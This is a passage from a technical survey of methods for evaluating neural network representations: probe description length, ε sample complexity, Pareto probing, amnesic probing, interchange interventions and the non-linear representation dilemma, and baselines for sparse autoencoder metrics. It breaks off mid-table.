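The reversal also appears if one uses only bits, so it is not due to a difference between bits and percentages. The random tags take 419 kilobits more than the real ones on layer 1 and 602 kilobits more on layer 2, so layer 2 has the wider gap by this measure too. The rankings differ because only selectivity subtracts the result of the control task.

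A probe can use any pattern that helps predict the real tags to shorten their code, including the identity of the word, which is easier to read from layer 1. Selectivity penalizes layer 1 for this, because knowing the word also makes the random tags easier to learn.

Both rankings are sound relative claims, but they suit different purposes. Layer 1 is the better choice for building a tagger from a small amount of labelled text, because it doesn't matter there whether the tagger relies on word identity. The control task is more relevant to whether ELMo has a general representation of nouns, beyond representing individual nouns, although selectivity doesn't answer that question conclusively either.

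*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), a study of a model that forecasts time series, combines the two measures. It counts a probe as selective only if the probe's code is shorter than the uncompressed code for the real labels but not for the control labels. ELMo would fail this test, since the online code compresses the random tags sevenfold even on layer 2. The test therefore makes sense only for control labels that a probe cannot learn once and reuse.

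### The loss-data curve

The online code depends on how quickly a probe learns, which a graph can also show. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) plot a probe's expected loss on new data, L(n), against the number n of labelled examples used to train it. Several familiar measures can be read from this plot, which they call the *loss-data curve*.

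Training a probe on a fixed dataset and then testing it gives the height of the curve at one value of n. Whitney and colleagues use the loss as the height, but accuracy works similarly. Mutual information depends on the height that the curve approaches with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible probe. The lower that height, the more information the representation has. Usable information depends on the corresponding height for a limited family of probes. Online description length is the area under the curve from zero to n. For representation A in the eight-label example, the curve has a height of 1 bit for the first two labels, 0.32 for the next two and 0.07 for the last four, so the area is 2.9 bits.

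A representation whose loss curve is always below another's ranks higher on all these measures. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the measure and on n. The order by loss changes where the curves cross, but the order by description length changes at a larger n, because the area under the curve still includes the examples before the crossing.

### A parity example

Whitney and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that compares a flawed representation that is easy to use with a perfect one that is hard to use. Each input is 20 random bits, and one secret subset of positions determines the label. The label is 1 if the bits at those positions include an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise.

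The first representation is a copy of the label that is wrong 10% of the time. Someone who trusts it is right 90% of the time, however many labelled examples they have. They can't do better, because the errors are random.

The second representation is the 20 bits themselves. Each labelled example gives one equation about which positions belong to the secret subset, and twenty independent equations determine the subset. Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, then finds it, and every prediction after that is correct.

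Before then, the raw bits are almost useless. With k independent examples, the equations determine the label of a new input only if that input is a combination of the earlier ones, which has probability 2^(k−20). Otherwise the learner has to guess, so the expected accuracy is

accuracy = ½ + ½ · 2^(k−20)

This is 50.05% with 10 independent examples, 51.6% with 15, 75% with 19 and 100% with 20. Random examples are not always independent, but 25 of them contain 20 independent ones about 97% of the time.

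The best representation therefore depends on the amount of data and, for some amounts, also on the measure. If the learner using the noisy label knows how noisy it is, each label takes 0.47 bits to encode. With the raw bits, each independent example takes 1 bit and the rest take none, so the total never exceeds 20 bits. After 30 random examples, the raw bits almost always give 100% accuracy, compared with 90% for the noisy label, but their description length is 20 bits, compared with 14. The raw bits have the shorter description length only from 43 examples onwards.

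The example also depends on a learner that can solve parity problems. A linear probe trained to minimise cross-entropy would learn nothing useful from the raw bits unless the secret subset had only one position. With that probe, the noisy label would score better than the raw bits at every dataset size. Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that all of these measures depend on the learning algorithm.

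### Fixing the loss instead of the data

Since rankings can change with the size of the dataset, Whitney and colleagues propose fixing the loss instead. The experimenter first states a tolerance ε, which is the loss at which they would consider the task solved. The *ε sample complexity* is the smallest number of labelled examples that achieves it:

εSC = min { n : L(n) ≤ ε }

*Surplus description length* adds up only the loss above the tolerance:

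SDL = Σ max(0, L(n) − ε), for n = 1, 2, 3, …

Lower values are better for both measures. Ordinary description length keeps growing as the dataset grows, unless the labels become perfectly predictable. Surplus description length stops growing once the loss has fallen to ε, as long as more data never makes the probe worse. Anyone with enough data to reach a loss of ε should therefore get the same value, apart from estimation error. If the dataset is too small, the experimenter can report only a lower bound, which shows that it is too early for a full ranking.

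But the tolerance can also determine which representation ranks higher. In the parity example, the noisy label has a loss of 0.47 bits from the start, so it meets a tolerance of 0.5 bits immediately, while the raw bits need 20 random examples. With a tolerance of 0.1 bits, the raw bits need 23 examples and the noisy label never meets it. Setting a tolerance therefore replaces a choice that often goes unnoticed (how much data to collect) with one that the experimenter has to state.

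Sometimes the application determines the tolerance. Whitney and colleagues give the example of an engineer who knows that an object detector with 80% accuracy is good enough and that labels are expensive. They also apply ε sample complexity to accuracy, so the engineer can look for the representation that reaches 80% with the fewest labels. For research, they suggest training a large model on the raw inputs and using its loss as the tolerance. That model then serves as a reference point for every representation, much like a baseline or ceiling.

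### Reversals on real data

Whitney and colleagues tested these measures on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They compared three representations: the last hidden layer of a network trained on photographs of objects, the raw pixels, and the eight numbers that an autoencoder uses to summarise each digit. They set the tolerance at a loss of 0.1.

| Representation | Loss: 60 examples | Description length | Loss: 31,936 examples | Description length | Examples needed to reach 0.1 |
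|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph network | 0.88 | 123 | 0.05 | 2,165 | 3,395 |
| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 147 | 0.10 | 5,002 | 31,936 |
| Autoencoder | 0.70 | 94 | 0.13 | 4,898 | more than 31,936 |

With 60 examples, the autoencoder is best by both loss and description length. With 31,936 examples, the photograph network is best by both. The autoencoder then has the highest loss, but its description length is still slightly shorter than that of the raw pixels because probes learned faster from it at the start. As in the parity example, the two measures rank a pair of representations differently.

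The numbers in the last column are approximate. Whitney and colleagues measured the loss only at dataset sizes about 1.6 times apart, and reported the first size at which it met the tolerance. For example, probes on the raw pixels may have first met the tolerance anywhere between roughly 20,400 and 31,936 examples.

Whitney and colleagues also repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo. With 461 labelled examples, layer 0 had the shortest description length, at 885, followed by layer 1 at 1,009 and layer 2 at 1,018. With 474,838 examples, layer 1 had the shortest, at 52,649, and layer 0 the longest, at 92,403. They write that the representation with the lowest loss also changes with dataset size. In this experiment, layer 1 had the lowest loss at both sizes, though its lead over layer 0 was only 0.01 at the smaller one, and layers 0 and 2 swapped second and third place.

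With a tolerance of 0.1, layer 1 needed 237,967 examples and layer 2 needed 474,838. Layer 0 had not reached the tolerance by then. Layer 2's surplus description length was 2.6 times layer 1's, but its ordinary description length was only 1.2 times layer 1's. The ordinary lengths are closer because most of each comes from loss within the tolerance, which is similar for the two layers.

### Excess description length

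To use the lowest achievable loss as the tolerance, an experimenter would have to know what it is, which they rarely do. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, replace it with the final model's loss on test data:

EDL = online description length − n × final test loss

Computing this measure requires only the training record and a test set. As the dataset grows, the measure approaches the surplus description length, provided that training approaches the lowest possible loss. Donoway and colleagues designed it to study fine-tuning, which may bring out an ability a language model already has or teach it a new one. They prove that the measure's expected value is zero for random labels that share no pattern between training and test data.

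Excess description length would need to be used carefully as a score for representations, because neither a high nor a low value always means that the representation is good. In the eight-label example, suppose that each probe's final test loss equals its average loss on the last block. The excess is then 2.94 − 0.59 = 2.35 bits for representation A and 6.95 − 5.90 = 1.05 bits for representation B. Representation B is worse but has the lower excess, because the probe learned so little from it. Excess description length measures how much the probe learned from the training labels, whereas surplus description length measures how many extra bits it needed to reach a standard that is the same for both representations.

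### Letting each representation choose its probe

A fixed probe may suit one representation better than another. *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* (Li, Bornschein and Hutter, 2023) therefore includes the choice of probe in the code. The method trains many probes side by side, from linear ones to ones with seven hidden layers, and encodes each label with a weighted mixture of their predictions. After each label, it shifts weight towards the probes that predicted it well. The mixture can rely mostly on a simple probe at first and on a complex one later, but the code is longer if the complex probe needs many labels before it predicts well.

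They compared six image networks on 19 datasets and averaged each network's rank across the datasets. ResNet-50, a network trained on labelled photographs, came third by linear-probe accuracy, fifth by the accuracy of the best probe with hidden layers, and last by the switching code. This suggests that the choice of probe affects the ranking, but it is weak evidence about how the networks compare. By their significance test, two average ranks must differ by at least 1.894, and under the switching code the average ranks of the third and sixth networks differ by only 0.63. They also report that BYOL, a method for learning from unlabelled images, produced a better ResNet-50 than SimCLR, another such method, but the difference under the switching code is 1.68, which is also below their threshold.

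Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, choose the probe with a method from Bayesian statistics. For each type of probe, they calculate the *evidence*, which is the probability of the whole set of labels, averaged over all probes of that type:

evidence = ∫ p(labels | f) p(f | representation, probe type) df

where f stands for the probe's outputs. A type that is too simple gives the observed labels a low probability because it cannot fit them. A type that is too flexible also gives them a low probability, because it could have produced many other sets of labels equally well. Immer and colleagues score each representation by its best type of probe. This is closely related to description length, since minus the base-2 logarithm of the evidence is itself a code length, and the variational code gives an upper limit on it.

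Under this approach, a property can be easy to extract even if a linear probe can't read it. If a curved boundary separates two classes, a small nonlinear probe can have higher evidence than a linear one. In experiments on 28 tasks, no random representation had higher evidence than a trained one. On some tasks about word forms and grammar, however, fastText's fixed word vectors had higher evidence than BERT's representations.

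### Accuracy against complexity

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) object in *Pareto Probing* that description length depends on the prior over probes. An experimenter who dislikes the ranking from the variational code can choose a different prior and may get a different ranking. The online code needs no explicit prior, but its length still depends on the training procedure.

"Pareto Probing: Trading Off Accuracy for Complexity" reports accuracy and complexity separately. It trains many probes on each representation and plots each probe's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is *Pareto optimal* if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the line through these probes is the representation's *Pareto frontier*. A representation whose frontier is always higher than another's is better at every level of complexity. If the frontiers cross, the plot shows at what complexity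 the ranking changes.

The complexity of a linear probe can be measured by the rank of its weight matrix or by the sum of the matrix's singular values. For a probe with hidden layers, complexity can be measured by shuffling the training labels and counting how many the probe can memorise. Unlike in a control task, the labels are shuffled for individual tokens rather than word types, and accuracy is measured on the training data.

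If one simply prefers the least complex probes, the best representation of parts of speech is, strangely, a *one-hot* vector, which has a separate entry for each word in the vocabulary and so only identifies the word. This is probably because a very simple probe can use little beyond each word's usual tag. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, probes were more accurate on one-hot and fastText vectors than on BERT's at every level of complexity, as measured by the singular values. In English, looking up each word's tag in the training data is already 86% accurate, which leaves little room for context to help.

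Pimentel and colleagues therefore argue for harder tasks, such as working out which word each word in a sentence depends on. They summarise the results with the *hypervolume*, the area under the frontier.

| Language | One fixed random vector per word | fastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| English | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Finnish | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Marathi | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
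| Turkish | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

On this harder task, BERT beats fastText in every language except Marathi. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, this reverses the ranking from the part-of-speech comparison, although Pimentel and colleagues measured complexity by singular values there and by memorisation here.

The hypervolume also requires the experimenter to choose a maximum complexity. Suppose probes on one representation reach 80% accuracy at a complexity of 0.1 and never improve, while probes on another are useless until they reach 90% at a complexity of 0.5. If the maximum is 1, the areas under the curves are 0.72 and 0.45, so the first representation scores higher. If the maximum is 10, they are 7.92 and 8.55, and the second scores higher. A memorisation score has a natural maximum of 100%, but the sum of the singular values has none. Pimentel and colleagues advise against reporting the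 hypervolume without the curves.

### What a ranking has to state

Whitney and colleagues' result for ELMo comes close to a fully checkable ranking. It specifies the property (part of speech), the data (the Penn Treebank), the probes (two hidden layers of 1,000 units), the learner (a standard training procedure with published settings) and the tolerance (a loss of 0.1). To reach that loss, probes need about half as many labelled examples on layer 1 as on layer 2. Another researcher could repeat the experiment and show that this is wrong, but could not do the same for the bare claim that layer 1 represents parts of speech better.

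The main omission from Whitney and colleagues' table is the spread over random seeds, since it gives only the average of four runs at each dataset size. The difference between the two layers is large enough that this may not matter here. It would matter for the accuracies in Voita and Titov's experiment, where changing the seed could reverse the ranking of the layers. The order of the examples can also change the length of an online code, though Li and colleagues found that this caused little trouble in practice.

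Anyone ranking whole networks also has to state where in each network the vectors come from. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) compares these locations in three families of large language models (Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3). Vectors taken after the second normalisation step in the layer 60% of the way through the network gave better results than the usual choice, the output of the final layer, on 21 of 24 tasks and in 78% of the 216 combinations of model and task. A network can therefore look worse than another because the experimenter probed it in an unfavourable place.

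## Whether the model uses what a probe finds

Every measure discussed so far, from accuracy to description length, scores what a separate probe can do with a network's vectors, and none uses the network's own output. Belinkov calls this a main limitation of probing.

Voita and Titov's code lengths support the claim that parts of speech are easier to extract from ELMo's first layer than from its second. They do not support the claim that ELMo relies on parts of speech in the first layer when it predicts words, or that the first layer is therefore a better representation. A reader may draw any of these three conclusions from the statement that the first layer represents parts of speech better.

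A network can encode a property without using it, and using a property can also make the network worse. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives a made-up example with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. After reading "The doctor told the patient she was unwell", the model answers that the patient was unwell, but when "he" replaces "she", it answers that the doctor was. Suppose this happens because the model's vectors represent doctors as male. A probe could then extract the gender, and the model would be using it, but few people would call the representation good for that reason.

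### What it takes to represent a property

By "representation", Harding means something stronger than a network's vectors. In this sense, common in the philosophy of cognitive science, saying that a model represents a property helps to explain what the model does. For this, Harding divides the network at some layer into a part that computes the vectors and a part that turns them into an output, and proposes three criteria:

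- *Information*: the vectors, taken over all the inputs of a task, carry information about the property.
- *Use*: the network uses this information to perform the task.
- *Misrepresentation*: it is possible, at least in principle, for a vector to be wrong about the property.

Harding describes these as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a strict definition. A revised version of the paper adds that practitioners could treat them as roughly necessary and sufficient in many experiments.

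In another of Harding's examples, BERT has had extra training to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that BERT treated "waltzes" as a verb. To check Information, the researcher can train a probe for parts of speech on BERT's vectors, with the usual baselines. To check Use, they would have to erase the part-of-speech information from the vectors, leave everything else in place, and see whether BERT's judgements get worse (an intervention Harding calls *ablate*). To check Misrepresentation, they would change the vector for "waltzes" so that the later layers treat the word as a noun (an intervention called *correct*). If BERT then accepts the sentence, the researcher's explanation has passed a serious test.

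If BERT misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb, a probe that labels it a verb has read the vector correctly, even though its answer is scored as wrong. A stronger probe might get the label right by using information that BERT doesn't use. The most accurate probe therefore may not be the one that best reflects what the model does.

Harding's first version claimed that misrepresentation is precisely what explains a model's failure on a particular input. The revised version counts it as one source of failure, which seems right. BERT might represent "waltzes" as a noun and still reject the sentence, for instance because "danced" seldom takes an object.

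### Properties that a model has no reason to use

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) looked for properties that satisfy Information without Use. They built *control datasets*, which Belinkov's survey describes as versions of a network's training data in which every example has the same value of some property. If every sentence is in the past tense, for example, tense cannot help the network choose between answers, so the network does not need to learn to work out the tense. Probes could still learn to predict such properties from the network's vectors. Ivanova and colleagues cite a related result from the same work, in which probes decoded a property that the experimenters had inserted at random into half the inputs in a synthetic dataset.

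As the results for untrained networks suggest, a network doesn't have to discard a property just because it has no use for it.

Varying the property at random during training gives stronger evidence that the network ignores it than holding the property constant. With random variation, a network whose answers depended on the property would make more mistakes, so training discourages using it. If the property never varies, training does nothing to stop the network from responding to it arbitrarily on new inputs. Neither design directly measures whether the output depends on the property.

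Belinkov lists other mismatches. Vanmassenhove, Du and Way (2017) reported that a probe's performance diverged from that of the network it probed. Tamkin and colleagues (2020) randomised the weights of chosen layers and then trained the network further on the probing task. The layers that mattered most for this training were not always the ones where probes had done well.

Lovering and colleagues (2021) reported a result more favourable to probing. Models tended to make predictions consistent with a property when description length showed that it was easy to extract. This is compatible with the results on control datasets, because a correlation over many properties allows exceptions, and Ravichander and colleagues produced exceptions on purpose. In ordinary training, a property that helps with the task is probably both easier to extract and more often used, since making it accessible to the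 network's later layers helps it perform the task. The more extractable of two properties is therefore the better guess for which one a model uses. Finding out whether a particular model uses a particular property requires changing the vectors and observing the effect on the output.

### Removing a property

*Amnesic probing*, from Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), does this by removing the property and measuring how much worse the model becomes at predicting words. The removal uses projection. If a linear probe finds the property along a direction w of length one, then

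h′ = h − (w · h) w

is the vector h with that direction flattened, so the probe can no longer read anything from it. Another linear probe may still find the property along a different direction, so the experimenter trains a new probe and removes its direction too, and continues until linear probes do no better than guessing.

Removing many directions from a vector damages it, whatever information they carry, so Elazar and colleagues compare the result with the effect of removing random directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model predicts 60% of hidden words correctly, 25% after losing 40 directions that carry part of speech, and 52% after losing 40 random ones. Removing any 40 directions would be expected to lower accuracy by about 8 points, so only the other 27 points of the 35-point drop are evidence that part of speech matters. If removing random directions had also lowered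 accuracy to 25%, the experiment would have given no evidence that part of speech matters more than anything else in the vector.

The finding is therefore a relative claim that compares the probes' directions with random ones, and this baseline can be too easy to beat. In the middle layer of Wang's model, for instance, nearly all the variance lay along one of 1,024 directions. Removing 40 random directions would take away, on average, only 4% of that direction's squared length, leaving it almost intact. If the probes' directions happened to overlap with it, removing them could do great damage that had little to do with part of speech. A stricter baseline would use random directions with a share of the variance similar to that of the probes' directions.

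A small effect is not conclusive either, because projection removes only what linear probes can find, and later layers may extract the property nonlinearly. Ivanova and colleagues point out that even a large effect shows only that the model needs the removed information, not where the model uses it. Removing part of speech from an early layer will impair the model even if the layers that process part of speech come much later.

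### Interchange interventions

Removing a property tests whether a network needs it. An *interchange intervention* tests the more detailed hypothesis that the network reaches its answer through a particular intermediate step. The experimenter states the hypothesis as a small algorithm and checks whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

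One common test asks a language model to complete a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and "Kristi gave it to". The right answer is Juana. A possible algorithm for this has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. If the giver is the second person, the algorithm answers with the first name, and otherwise with the second. The intervention then goes as follows:

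1. Run the network on this sentence (the base) and save its hidden vector at some layer.
2. Run it on another sentence (the source), in which the giver is the person named first, and save that vector too.
3. Copy the part of the source vector that supposedly holds the variable into the base vector.
4. Let the network finish from the altered vector, and compare its answer with the algorithm's answer after the same swap. The algorithm now takes the giver to be the first person, so it answers Kristi.

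*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. If they agree on every possible intervention, the algorithm is, roughly, a *causal abstraction* of the network.

The difficulty lies in finding the part of the vector that holds the variable, since networks often spread information over many units. Geiger and colleagues proposed *distributed alignment search*, which first transforms the vector with an invertible function φ, called an alignment map. The swap takes place among the transformed numbers, and the inverse of φ turns the result back into a vector that the network can continue from:

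new vector = φ⁻¹(swapped numbers from φ(source), remaining numbers from φ(base))

The search trains φ to make the network's answers match the algorithm's. Like a probe, φ may therefore succeed because of the network or because of its own training. Geiger and colleagues allowed only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity.

### With unrestricted maps, every algorithm fits

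Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the method loses its meaning unless φ is restricted. If φ can be any invertible function, then under five assumptions every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task. This holds at least for interventions that copy values from other runs, as in the example.

| Assumption | How plausible it is |
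|---|---|
| One could list the possible inputs one by one | True of text and digital images |
| In every layer, different inputs give different hidden states | Sutter and colleagues prove it, with probability one, for transformers with random weights |
| From every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible answer | Can fail in theory, but seldom seems to in practice |
| The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer | Likely for large networks and most algorithms |
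| The network solves the task | The experimenter can check |

A later theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues extends the result in the second row to trained decoder-only models, and to the last token's vector alone, which Sutter and colleagues had left as a conjecture.

The proof builds a map, φ, that works like a lookup table. Since every input has its own hidden state, φ can be chosen so that each transformed number alone identifies the whole input. After a swap, the combined numbers therefore identify both the base and the source, which is enough to calculate the algorithm's answer. Ordinary inputs never produce most of these combinations, so φ⁻¹ can send each of them anywhere. The proof maps each one to a hidden state from which the rest of the network gives the algorithm's answer. The network's outputs then match the algorithm's perfectly because the algorithm's computation is built into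 φ.

This result resembles the 2020 theorem about BERT, which Pimentel, a coauthor, also helped to prove. The earlier theorem implies that representations are equally informative as long as they distinguish all their inputs, and this one implies that all algorithms for a task describe a network equally well.

### Perfect scores from untrained networks

A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues tried this with three kinds of map: one that leaves the vector unchanged, a linear one, and a nonlinear one made from an invertible neural network.

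In their simplest task, a small network receives four short vectors and must decide whether the first two match each other if and only if the last two do. The trained networks were over 99% accurate. With linear maps, agreement with an algorithm that computes both matches separately fell substantially in the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had also found. With nonlinear maps, agreement was nearly perfect in all layers, so the drop with linear maps does not establish that the variables are gone by the third layer. Even in networks with random weights, agreement exceeded 80% with the most complex map.

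The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues tested four sizes of Pythia, from 31 to 410 million parameters, on the task with Juana and Kristi. Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet nonlinear maps reached 100% agreement with the algorithm on untrained models of every size, and lower agreement on the two smaller models after full training. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around step 3,000 of its training, but an eight-layer nonlinear map agreed with the algorithm almost perfectly at every step from zero. Linear maps followed the model's progress more closely and approached perfect agreement only at the end of training.

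These scores come from favorable conditions. Each map was trained on two passes through a million interventions, and each intervention swapped half of the transformed numbers. On an untrained model, one map's loss stayed flat for about 2,000 steps and then dropped suddenly, which suggests that the map itself was learning a solution. The result was also less consistent when Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on five other training runs of the largest model. In one run the trained model never learned the task, and in another they failed to find a good map.

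The untrained models cannot do the task, so they do not satisfy the theorem's last assumption. Strictly speaking, the algorithm is not an abstraction of them, because the two disagree even without interventions. Interchange intervention accuracy still reached 100%, so a perfect score does not by itself establish that an algorithm is an abstraction of a model. Reporting the model's accuracy without interventions would expose these cases, but not cases where a model does the task by some other method.

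### Telling two algorithms apart

Sutter and colleagues also ran an experiment on networks whose algorithm they knew. Given three conditions, A, B and C, the networks had to decide whether "A and B, or B and C" is true. One algorithm computes "A and B" and "B and C" and then checks whether either holds. Another computes "A or C" and then checks whether B also holds. The two always give the same output, so testing a network's answers can't distinguish them. Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to store the first algorithm's intermediate results in chosen neurons, and other networks to store the second's.

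| Network trained to use | Agreement with "A and B, or B and C" (linear map) | Agreement with "B, and A or C" (linear map) |
|---|---|---|
| "A and B, or B and C" | about 100% | about 75% |
| "B, and A or C" | about 65% | about 100% |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm in both cases, but with nonlinear maps the differences almost completely vanished. The experiment supports using linear maps, but its design favours them. Training placed the variables in particular neurons, so even the map that leaves vectors unchanged could find them. A network trained without such guidance may store its variables in a form that is harder to find.

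The dilemma in the title is that linear maps may miss variables that the network stores nonlinearly, while unrestricted maps find every variable everywhere. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose a level of complexity in between, and note that researchers never resolved the same dispute about probes. They advise researchers to decide case by case, and to use linear maps where they have reason to think that the property has a linear form. Some research has found curved arrangements, such as the days of the week lying on a circle. These are less of a problem for linear maps than they seem, because a linear map can isolate the plane that contains the circle.

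### Replies and repairs

In the same paper, Sutter and colleagues concede that the map in their proof is an extreme case of overfitting, and they test whether trained maps generalise to new cases. In the main experiments, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When the test used different names, the nonlinear map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model it still agreed perfectly, and a linear map did reasonably well. The paper's appendix reports this difference, but its discussion mentions only that the map fails to generalise. The earlier perfect scores on untrained models seem to have depended on testing with names from the training data, much as a probe's score on a control task depends on testing with words from its training data.

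So a difference between trained and untrained networks reappears once the test requires generalisation. This is encouraging, but it rests on one task and one size of model. On the task with four vectors, a map also memorised its training examples. For an algorithm that copies the first vector, agreement on new data stayed near 50%, about what guessing would give. With 1,000 training examples, a nonlinear map exceeded 99% on those same examples, but with 1.28 million it could not get above 55% even on the data it had trained on.

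Others had already raised doubts about linear maps. Makelov and colleagues (2024) showed that swapping part of a vector can change a model's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway, which can mislead the experimenter into thinking they have found the variable. Wu and colleagues replied that these illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether they count as illusions depends on how one defines causality. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) made the same point about definitions. Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed that several algorithms can fit one network, and that one algorithm can fit several parts of it. It is therefore risky to report high agreement for a single algorithm without testing its rivals.

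Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) applied Hewitt and Liang's idea of a control task to causal abstraction. Like Geiger and colleagues, they found that causal abstraction methods sometimes score above chance on models with random weights. An interchange experiment therefore needs much the same comparisons as a probe: an untrained network, a control task, and test cases that the map could not have memorised.

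### What an intervention adds to a comparison

Suppose a probe extracts tense equally well from two networks. Removing the tense information from one network lowers its word-prediction accuracy by 20 points more than removing comparable random directions does, but removing it from the other makes no difference. Probe scores could not have revealed this, because they measure what someone outside the network can read from it. The removal test shows what the network's own later layers respond to, which is usually what people want to know when they try to explain a model's behaviour.

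The result still depends on choices such as the baseline, the family of maps and the inputs. It also depends on the task, which is part of Harding's Use criterion. A network might use part of speech to judge grammar but ignore it when judging whether a review is positive. Agreement of 100% with an algorithm is stronger evidence for that algorithm when a rival gets 75% than when the rival also gets 100%.

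Even a measurement that everyone accepted would show how much the network depends on the property, not how good the representation is. Suppose a network answers yes-or-no questions about tense using a single internal signal that is right 80% of the time. Removing the signal leaves the network guessing, so its accuracy falls from 80% to 50%. Suppose another network has two copies of a signal that is right 99% of the time. Removing one copy doesn't change its accuracy, so the removal test makes the less accurate signal look far more important.

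## Quality claims about sparse autoencoder features

A probe can only detect a property that someone has already labelled. To find properties that nobody thought to label, many researchers use a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a network that learns a large set of directions and rebuilds each representation as a sum of a few of them. They call these directions *features* and describe them in words, such as "the colour black" or "economic development". They often also claim that the features are concepts the model uses. Nobody has a list of a real model's concepts to check this against, so the evidence consists of scores, which need baselines as much as a probe's accuracy does.

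### How an SAE learns its features

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns a representation x into a long list z of feature activations, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximation x̂ of the representation:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and σ is a function that sets most activations to zero. In the classic design, training minimises

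‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second penalises activity. Suppose the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the representation is (3, 4). The SAE can rebuild it as 3 times (1, 0) plus 4 times (0, 1), or as 5 times (0.6, 0.8). Both reconstructions are exact, but the first has a total activity of 7 and the second has 5, so training favours the single direction.

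The motivation for SAEs is the *superposition hypothesis*, that a network stores more concepts than its vectors have dimensions by giving each concept a direction and using few of them at a time. SAEs therefore have many more features than the representation has dimensions. For example, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. These SAEs reconstruct 2,304-dimensional vectors from 73,728 features, with 80 to 320 active at a time. Newer designs control the number of active features more directly. TopK keeps only the k largest activations for each vector, BatchTopK fixes the average number of active features over a batch of vectors, and JumpReLU learns an activation threshold for each feature.

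*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. The experimenter knows which property an ordinary probe is meant to predict and tests how well it does so, but has to find out what, if anything, each of an SAE's tens of thousands of probes predicts.

### Four scores

Korznikov and colleagues consider four kinds of score that researchers have taken as evidence that an SAE found real features.

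*Explained variance* measures the reconstruction:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

The metric is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that does no better than always returning the average representation, so it already includes a baseline.

*Automated interpretability* measures how well a description fits a feature. Korznikov and colleagues give a language model up to 15 texts on which the feature is most active and ask for a short description. A second model receives the description and 100 texts, half of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do. The score is the second model's accuracy, so random guessing gives 0.5.

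*Sparse probing* tests whether single features correspond to known properties, such as the language of a text or a person's profession. The experimenter picks the feature whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the property, then trains a probe on that feature alone (or on the five features with the largest differences).

*Causal editing* uses the RAVEL benchmark and resembles an interchange intervention. The experimenter encodes the model's representation of "Paris", replaces some of the feature activations with those for "Tokyo", and decodes the result. A trained mask selects which activations to replace. The model should now place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages how well the edit changes the intended fact and how well it preserves the others.

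An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5 on that average, because it never changes the intended fact and always preserves the others.

### Loss recovered

Explained variance treats all errors of the same size alike, although some matter more to the model than others. Researchers therefore also insert the reconstruction into the model in place of the original representation and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. *Loss recovered* places the result on a scale:

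loss recovered = (L_floor − L_SAE) / (L_floor − L_original)

Here L is the model's cross-entropy. The usual floor is the loss after replacing the layer's output with zeros, as in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025). The later layers then receive no information about the text, so this floor is very easy to beat.

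With invented numbers, suppose the model's loss is 3.5 bits per token normally and 3.9 bits with the SAE's reconstructions.

| Floor | Loss at the floor (bits) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 13.5 | 96% |
| The average representation | 10.5 | 94% |
| An SAE with random directions | 4.3 | 50% |

The SAE does the same damage in every row, but its score depends on the floor. It looks nearly perfect at 96% when the floor is zeros, but scores 50% when the floor is a random SAE, because it removes only half of the damage that an SAE does without learning any directions. The zero floor also makes improvements look smaller. An improved SAE with a loss of 3.7 bits would halve the remaining damage, which would raise the score from 96% to 98% against zeros and from 50% to 75% against the random SAE.

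Reporting the increase in loss, here 0.4 bits, avoids having to choose a floor, but readers must then judge whether 0.4 bits is a lot.

### SAEs on untrained transformers

Probes can score well on networks with random weights, and Heap and colleagues tested whether SAEs can too. They trained TopK SAEs on several versions of each of five Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

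| Version | Weights | Token vectors at the input |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, keeping token vectors | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Trained |
| Re-randomised throughout | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained vectors |
| Step 0 | The model's actual starting weights | The model's actual starting vectors |
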